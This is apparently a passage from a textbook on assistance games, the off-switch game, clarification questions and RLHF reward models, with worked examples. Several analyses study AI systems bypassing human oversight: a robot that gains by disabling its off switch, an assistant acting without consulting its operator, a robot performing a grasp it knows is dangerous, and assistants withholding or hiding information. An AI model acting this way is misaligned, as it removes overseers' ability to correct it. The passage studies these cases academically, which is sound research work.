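A paramedic who knows that the robot is watching might exaggerate her turn to the left to show where she is going. The hidden-goal MDP takes her behaviour as an input, so it doesn't account for this change. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) solves for her behaviour as well as the robot's. Its model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who receive the same reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where a^H is the person's action, a^R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player.

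The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a person's morning routine might try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot aims to help the person get her coffee.

Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the person acts as well as she can for her own immediate purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way can be a poor way to teach. In their example, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

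Let θ be 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. She should give up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

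In simulations with 500 different reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that robots performed better after demonstrations designed to inform them than after expert demonstrations. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the person likewise behaves informatively because this makes the robot more helpful to her.

### From a game to a POMDP

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking task to explain when an assistance game becomes a POMDP. A person wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Suppose that she chooses by looking only at her recipe and what is already prepared. The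 conversion then takes four steps:

1. Include the recipe θ in the hidden state, alongside the visible ingredients s.
2. Write down a model of the person, π_H(a^H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of her actions.
3. Make her action part of how the world changes. After the robot's action a^R, the probability that she does a^H and the ingredients become s′ is π_H(a^H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), while θ stays the same.
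4. Treat her action as the robot's observation.

Only one decision maker is left, so this is an ordinary POMDP. Its solution is the robot's best response to that model of the person. If she prepares a tomato, the robot can rule out the sandwich, but if she prepares meat, the robot may learn nothing because both recipes need meat.

The second step fails if she plans around the robot. She may prepare a tomato first because she expects the robot to infer her goal from that choice. The robot's best response then depends on why she chose the tomato, which depends on what she expects the robot to do. So nobody can write down a model of her behavior before solving the game.

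Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The result is again a POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. The best policies therefore need only the visible state and the robot's belief about θ.

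The number of rules grows quickly with the number of recipes. With four choices for each player and two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at every step. With ten recipes, it has more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules. While planning, their algorithm already has the robot's intended response to each of the person's actions. Because the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out her best action directly and search only the robot's four choices. The method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, as long as she tends to choose higher-value actions.

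The coordinator makes the problem computable, but it assumes that the two players have settled on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way.

### Where the comparison with searching is loose

Each part of the corridor search has a counterpart in helping a person, but none of the matches is exact.

| Searching for a victim | Helping a person | Where the match is loose |
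|---|---|---|
| A potential goal, such as a room | A candidate reward function | A room either holds the victim or doesn't, while rewards come in degrees |
| A landmark that gives information about nearby rooms | Something the person does or says | A window looks the same whatever the robot will do next, while people choose signals with the response in mind |
| Arrival at the right room | The person's approval | Seeing the victim settles the question, while a person may approve of a bad result |
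| A victim who cannot move | Wishes that stay the same | She may still be finding out what she wants |

Because rewards come in degrees, a compromise can be the best choice. If the office robot has seen no demonstration, 90 items of one kind are worth 45 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. But a rescue robot that stopped halfway between two rooms would help nobody. A reward function also doesn't have to define an end to the task, so the office robot may have no equivalent of finding the victim.

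Strategic signals can make a robot either more or less reliable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who each add one block to a small tower. She wants either both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. A robot that reads her action literally assumes she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal. It initially gives "both at the side" a probability of 0.25. If she places her block at the side, the probability rises only to

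$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac12} = 0.4$$

so the robot puts its own block on top. If she starts with the top instead, she has already spoiled her design. Whenever the robot's initial probability is below 1/3, nothing she does will get her both blocks at the side.

A robot that expects to be taught instead reasons that if she had wanted one of each, she would have used the top block to signal that, since doing so loses her no reward. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean "both at the side" and becomes certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever the person can signal every goal without sacrificing any reward.

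The robot's certainty depends on her knowing the convention. If she wants one of each but picks her first move at random, this robot gets the tower wrong half the time. With the same initial belief, it would fail in 37.5% of cases, compared with 25% for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac nevertheless favour the responsive robot because a person can always steer it to either design, but this helps only someone who has learned how to do so.

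The person may also not know her own goal yet. People often discover their preferences by trying things, as a LessWrong review of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) points out. The paper simulates people who repeatedly choose among options while learning which they like. An assistant that modelled their learning improved the results of all four imperfect learning methods tested. An assistant that assumed they already knew what they wanted and only made random mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) proposes a broader remedy, in which the assistant keeps a belief about the person's biases as well as her reward function. This model is more realistic, but the assistant must infer more from the same behaviour.

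### A building assistant with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, counting air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

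Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person, which turned the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They then trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even a version with extra help built only 7% of the house.

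In AssistanceZero, one neural network predicts the person's next action and the type of block that belongs at each position. A separate search program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. About 11,000 probabilities, one for each type of block at each position, are enough to estimate the reward for changing a block, so the network doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The person's own actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone.

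Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results with a simulated person that combined imitation with planning. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people, while models that only imitated recordings of five people built too slowly.

They then tested the assistant with real participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave an average of 4.0 to an expert human assistant, 3.1 to AssistanceZero, and 1.7 to an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra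 blocks.

This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully under great uncertainty about a goal. But the training program had the true plan of every practice house, so the network could be trained to predict it. Few everyday tasks provide the true goal for training. The comparison also leaves out assistants trained on human ratings, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to single building moves. Because the simulated person followed a fixed model, it and the assistant could not develop new signals together during training.

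Language models can also guess an unstated goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether they can name a person's full goal when a robot has received only part of it. In one set of problems, the best model identified 88% of all the goal conditions and 75% of the hidden ones. An answer is correct only if it contains the whole goal, so a model with these scores can still get many problems wrong.

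### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly might develop their own signals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study this over T rounds, in which the person's preference θ can change from one round to the next. In each round she acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Assistance regret measures how far they fall short of a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

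$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t,\pi_A^t;\theta_t)$$

Here π_H assigns an action to each preference, and π_A assigns a response to each action. The first sum uses the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and the second uses the policies actually followed.

If the person has only five actions, a fixed assistant policy can offer at most five responses. The pair has to find the responses that together best serve all her preferences, and each extra response adds less when the others already serve most of those preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to build efficient algorithms with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), or √T if the pair starts with a shared codebook for interpreting sequences of actions.

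Both rates grow more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would earn 0.8 per round, the learners' long-run average is at least about 0.51. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction of the best pair's reward unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

These guarantees require the person to follow a learning algorithm too. They also require the assistant to see the reward after every round, although it never sees θ. Many real assistants get no such score. Finally, the person's preferences may change, but not in response to what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn without this last assumption.

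### When each side sees only part of the world

In the games so far, the person's preference is the only hidden information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) covers games where the person and the assistant may also each see only part of the world. Finding the best pair of policies is then NEXP-hard, so in the worst case it takes at least exponential time.

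A shared goal can give an assistant a reason to be open about its failures. In one example, an assistant installs software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment gives the pair a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If she can't tell whether it worked, she should not run the experiment, and the reward is 0. If the assistant turns on error logging before installing, she runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average reward rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging even though it reveals failures, whereas an assistant trained only to win approval might hide them.

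But even an assistant that shares the person's goal sometimes has a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. A helpful assistant can have a reason to interfere even though, by Good's theorem, free information cannot hurt a single rational agent.

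Suppose, however, that she asks for a list of available software versions. The assistant knows which ones will work on her computer but cannot send her a message. It can still help by deleting the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion removes information, but if she knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, as it is here, at least one best pair of policies always avoids it. If the assistant can send messages, it doesn't need to delete anything.

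An assistant may also interfere with a person's choice to learn what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers built for ordinary processing, and the assistant wants to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics. If it mislabels one as a graphics machine, her choice will reveal the answer, which will help with later decisions. The assistant would not need this trick if she had a way to state her preference and did so.

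The third reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The right choice is worth 4 on average, and the wrong one is always worth 0. A short summary tells her which setting is right, and the full manual also tells her whether it is worth 1 or 7. A perfectly rational person would do equally well with both. Emmons and colleagues instead model someone who errs more often when the options seem close in value. At one level of rationality, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she errs more often when she knows the right choice is worth only 1.

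In this example, the summary is more useful than the manual only if the person is rational enough. Below that level, the manual is better because knowing that 7 is at stake prevents more serious mistakes. An assistant that misjudges how she makes decisions could therefore withhold information she needed, even though it shares her goal.

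## Asking, acting or leaving the decision to a person

An assistant that can only watch a person may take a long time to work out what she wants. Asking her is often quicker, but it uses her time and attention. Suppose the operator radios "make the victim safe", and the rescue robot is 70% sure that she wants it to carry the victim out rather than give first aid. The action she meant is worth 1, and the other action is worth 0. The robot can act on its best guess, or it can first ask a question that reveals which action she meant but subtracts c from the value of the result.

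### When a question is worth its price

If acting ends the task, acting now is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking a question. The robot should ask whenever c is less than 0.3.

Now suppose the operator is watching and can correct a mistake at a cost of k, after which the robot does the right thing. Acting now is then worth

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (1-k) = 1 - 0.3k$$

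and the robot should ask only if c is less than 0.3k. (This assumes that k is below 1. Otherwise the operator would do better to leave the mistake alone.) A correction supplies the same information as an answer, but she has to give one only 30% of the time, while every question costs her something. If a correction and a question take equal effort, the robot should never ask.

Some mistakes do harm that no correction can undo. Moving a person with a broken spine is one. If a wrong action causes a permanent loss of h on top of the correction, the robot should ask whenever

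$$c < 0.3\,(k+h)$$

| What happens after a wrong action | Value of acting now | Ask if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| The task is over | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The operator corrects it at a cost of 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| She corrects it, but harm of 2 remains | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| The task is over, and harm of 2 remains | 0.10 | 0.90 |

No fixed confidence threshold can replace this calculation. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.05, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 95% if acting is final, below 75% if correcting a mistake lowers utility by 0.2, and below about 98% if a mistake also does harm that lowers utility by 2. A robot that is 90% sure should ask in the first and third cases but not in the second.

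The operator's answer may also be wrong. If the robot can't undo its action and the answer is right with probability r, following it is worth r − c, so asking is worthwhile only if c is less than r − 0.7. This limit is 0.3 for a fully reliable answer and 0.2 when r = 0.9. When r is 0.7 or less, asking has no value, because even a contrary answer would leave the robot's original guess at least as likely as the alternative.

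### Estimating the value of a question in a conversation

Most requests have more than two possible meanings, and the assistant starts without a probability for each. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing quantities. Its method, REVOIR, repeats three steps at each turn.

The method first estimates how likely each possible user intent is. A language model proposes several intents in plain words (five in the question-answering experiments) and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far. The scores, rescaled to sum to 1, serve as probabilities.

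REVOIR then estimates what would follow from acting and from asking. For each possible intent, the model plays the user and writes the answer or correction that such a user would give, and REVOIR updates its belief accordingly. Let R(b) be the expected reward of acting under belief b, after subtracting the user's cost of reading the result. In simplified form, the two values are

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{correction}}\big[R(b') - C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$

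$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

where b′ is the belief after the user's reply. The correction term is zero when the user accepts the result, and it disappears if acting ends the conversation.

Finally, REVOIR asks when V^ask is higher than V^act and acts otherwise. For the rescue robot, R(b) is 0.7 and the correction term is 0.3(1 − k), so the rule gives the same thresholds as the calculation above.

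REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can reject a question that is useful only together with a second one, as the corridor robot would reject the first of two sensor readings. The method is also only as good as a language model's guesses of the probabilities and rewards.

The first set of experiments used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and a language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The information-gain method is allowed as many words as REVOIR but scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. Under the entropy rule, the model asks questions until uncertainty falls below a fixed level. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting.

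| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections when the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Entropy rule | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, which matches the derivation, while ReAct and the entropy rule asked more. The differences in quality are small, partly because the scale leaves little room for improvement. Even a model that paraphrased the right answer scored only 0.619. With this small model, REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct was that it required less effort from the user. With a smaller word limit, it scored 0.564 with about one question and 1.25 corrections per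 conversation.

With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. Giving the ReAct agent more time to reason did not close the gap. Above "low" reasoning effort, the agent asked for very little clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar trend in other reasoning models. They suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether the model has understood the question.

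Asking less is not always a mistake. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than any of the interactive methods did. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The grading did not penalise long answers, so the model could hedge like this without losing marks, but a robot that has to choose between first aid and a stretcher can't.

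The second set of experiments used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where an assistant makes breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences that the meal satisfies. The first column of scores covers user profiles from the fine-tuned model's training data, and the second covers new ones.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
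|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| A model told the true preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new users is the fairer comparison, because with familiar users the example profiles could include the user REVOIR was serving.

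The decision rule explains only part of these REVOIR results, which come from a version that tracks the probability of each preference separately. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences, without examples, scored 33–36%, no better than ReAct. The examples probably explain why REVOIR did better with two questions than the assistant that always asked did with 22, since without them REVOIR only matched that assistant.

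All the users in both sets of experiments were simulated. In a check with nine human annotators, their judgments of whether an answer was satisfactory matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR kept its advantage on the factual questions when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the assistant's questions, even though REVOIR's internal model of the user did not account for this.

### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

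If corrections are cheap, an assistant might seem able to manage without questions altogether. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove that it will then keep making mistakes on ambiguous requests. They count a request as ambiguous if even the best guess, given everything the agent has learned, is wrong with at least some fixed probability. If a fraction γ of T requests are ambiguous, an agent that never asks makes a number of mistakes proportional to γT. An agent that asks k questions about each ambiguous request, each with m equally informative answers, makes on the order of

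$$\gamma\, T\, m^{-k}$$

mistakes on them. With 300 ambiguous requests, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions about each would reduce the bound by a factor of four, from 300 to 75.

The first half of this result follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous request. The fraction γ is not fixed in practice, because an agent that remembers corrections should meet fewer ambiguous requests over time. The theorem penalizes mistakes but not questions, so it shows that an agent must ask questions to avoid certain mistakes, but it doesn't show whether those questions are worth asking.

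In a related result, an agent that learns preferences only by asking questions does not ask when it is certain, so it keeps serving Coke to someone who now prefers Sprite. An agent that also learns from corrections makes about one mistake each time a preference changes.

Liang and colleagues tested both channels with simulated people, 40 using a household robot and 20 shopping online. The agents learned the users' preferences and took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agents learned again and took another test.

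| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the household agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It was confident in its notes about what people used to want, and it rarely asked again. In these tests, corrections alone did nearly as well as questions and corrections combined. Questions helped mainly earlier, by preventing many of the first mistakes. How much that matters depends on k, the burden of a correction, and h, the harm a correction cannot undo.

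An assistant that asks must also choose what to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that has learned from a few demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. The demonstrator may have kept the cup well away from a laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to a person. The robot can show two possible movements and ask which is better.

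The usual approach starts from what the demonstrations seemed to imply, so the robot wastes its first questions correcting false impressions. Merker and colleagues first sort the task's features into three groups. They keep the robot's belief about features that the demonstrator handled consistently, discard its belief about those the demonstrator neglected, and assume that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, have almost no weight. The robot then asks the question it expects to reduce entropy the most. This is a good criterion here because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns features that matter.

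In simulation, this raised the quality of the robot's preferred movements by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 versions of the tasks. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

In half the conditions of a 12-person study, the robot also told participants which feature it was unsure about. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and the simulations suggest that this worry was justified. When simulated people attended only to the neglected feature, their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the rest, and the early benefit sometimes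 faded as the robot asked more questions.

The robot in the study with people had a correct list of neglected features. A robot that has to infer the list from demonstrations will sometimes discard a correct belief and then have to ask questions to recover it.

### Leaving the decision to a person

Instead of asking what a person wants, a machine can announce what it is about to do and let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this choice to study whether a machine would allow a person to switch it off. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

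- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for an expected value of E[U].
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

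so waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, because the person's decision tells the robot whether U is positive.

Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting, with the off switch left alone, is worth 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting at once.

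The robot gains from waiting only if her decision is related to U. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability instead, waiting would be worth between 0 and E[U], so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

People also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value U has. Waiting is then worth

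$$0.6\,(1-e) - 0.4\,e = 0.6 - e$$

which is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. Above an error rate of 40%, acting directly is better. The limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, just as an operator's answer was worthless unless it was right more often than the robot's guess. Someone who approves everything without looking is wrong exactly 40% of the time, so waiting for her approval is worth the same as acting. Waiting must also be free, or nearly so. If it costs f, the condition becomes e + f < 0.4.

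A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, and it loses something if the person might err at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

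Higher stakes do not always favour waiting. If the bad outcome is −10 instead of −1, acting is worth −3.4, so the robot's real alternative is to switch itself off. Waiting is worth 0.6 − 4.6e, which is positive only if e is below 13%. But people usually take more care when more depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting her allow the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

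where e is now the base of the natural logarithm and a larger β means more mistakes. Under this formula, a person who errs 40% of the time with one unit at stake errs only 1.7% of the time with ten. Waiting is then worth about 0.29, and the robot should leave the decision to her after all.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait, Δ, is

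$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her overruling the robot in the right cases, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. For a perfectly rational person and a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.083 when σ is 1, and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. A confident robot therefore gains so little by waiting that even a tiny penalty for waiting or a rare human error would outweigh the gain.

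A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made the robot less useful, because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot has no other way to learn U. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5. But if a set of records would reveal U exactly, a robot that disabled the switch, read the records and then decided would get 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well the agent's uncertainty matches the facts and what information it can get elsewhere. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that infers what an imperfect person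 really wants can serve her better than one that obeys her literally.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further doubts. A machine might not value learning, for example if it chooses by some rule other than maximising expected value. And a machine that does value learning might not be certain that a person's decision will reveal what she prefers. This second doubt covers both human error and cases where the machine's model of the person is wrong.

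### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

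| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing from being consulted. She refuses to run the code on version 1.0, where its average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

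They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without consulting her and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. So an assistant that shares her goal sometimes acts without consulting a perfectly rational person, which never happens in the original game when the robot is uncertain of U.

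If the assistant could tell the person the type of code, she could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer to her without loss if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything it knows.

Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best policy has the assistant bypass her for one type of code. She then makes fewer of the decisions, but the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. More information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may also defer less when it can send more messages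 but still cannot report everything. How often a machine defers is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it serves the person.

The best pairs of policies may require the person to understand what it means when the assistant consults her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can go wrong if she does not. Its model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which a machine chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. If the person always oversees, that game reduces to the original off-switch game.

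In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, this is worth +430 on average to the operator. If a bracket is failing, the load may topple, and the average is −840. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket. The operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so by her reckoning the grasp is worth

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = +49$$

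and she would approve it if asked. The robot expects this. A question costs 100 and would change nothing, so it does not ask, and it carries out a grasp that it knows to be dangerous. Both sides want the same outcome, and each decision makes sense given what the other will do.

The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the danger from the question and stops the grasp. The robot should ask whenever the probability that she would mind the accident is above 100/840, or about 12%. Her initial 30% estimate of the chance of a hazard no longer affects the decision. An operator who ignored what the question implies would step in only if her initial estimate were above 34%.

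Without such an understanding, she may have to learn from an accident. A grasp from a failing shelf causes a visible accident 90% of the time, and one is enough to reveal the problem. The robot can also teach her by asking a question that she will ignore the first time, as long as she treats it as evidence in the next round. Tong shows that if the robot puts enough weight on future rounds, this is better than never asking. It works only while the robot reserves its questions for real hazards. If it asked before every grasp, she would learn nothing from a question and would go back to approving a grasp that she valued at +49.

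## Rewards learned from human feedback as a test of success

The operator and the paramedic were present while the robot worked, so it could watch them, ask them or leave a decision to them. Developers of AI assistants often collect human judgements beforehand instead, then train the assistant using a program that predicts how people would judge its output. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common late stage in training language models.

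### From comparisons to a policy

The procedure begins with a model that can already write plausible answers, and it has three steps.

1. People see two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same request x and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that predicts these choices. They usually assume that

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

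so two answers with equal rewards split the choices evenly, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time.

3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy π to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, a frozen copy of the original model is used to compute the KL penalty, and the PPO algorithm updates the policy.

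In planning terms, the reward model is the goal test. It plays the same role as seeing the victim in the corridor, but it is only an estimate. After the comparisons, the belief b still covers many possible reward functions, and developers usually keep only the one that fits the comparisons best.

Discarding the rest is sometimes harmless. If the agent will act once and learn nothing more, only the average reward under its belief matters, and a single reward function can store that average. But the best-fitting function may not be the average. Suppose carrying the victim out has a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, because the victim may have a spinal injury, and first aid has a reward of 0.8 either way. The most likely reward function favours carrying, but the average reward for carrying is −0.2, so first aid is better on average.

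The loss is larger when the agent could still learn about its goal. With a fixed reward function, it plans as if it will never learn more, so, like an agent using QMDP, it has no reason to give up reward for information.

### What optimisation does to the errors

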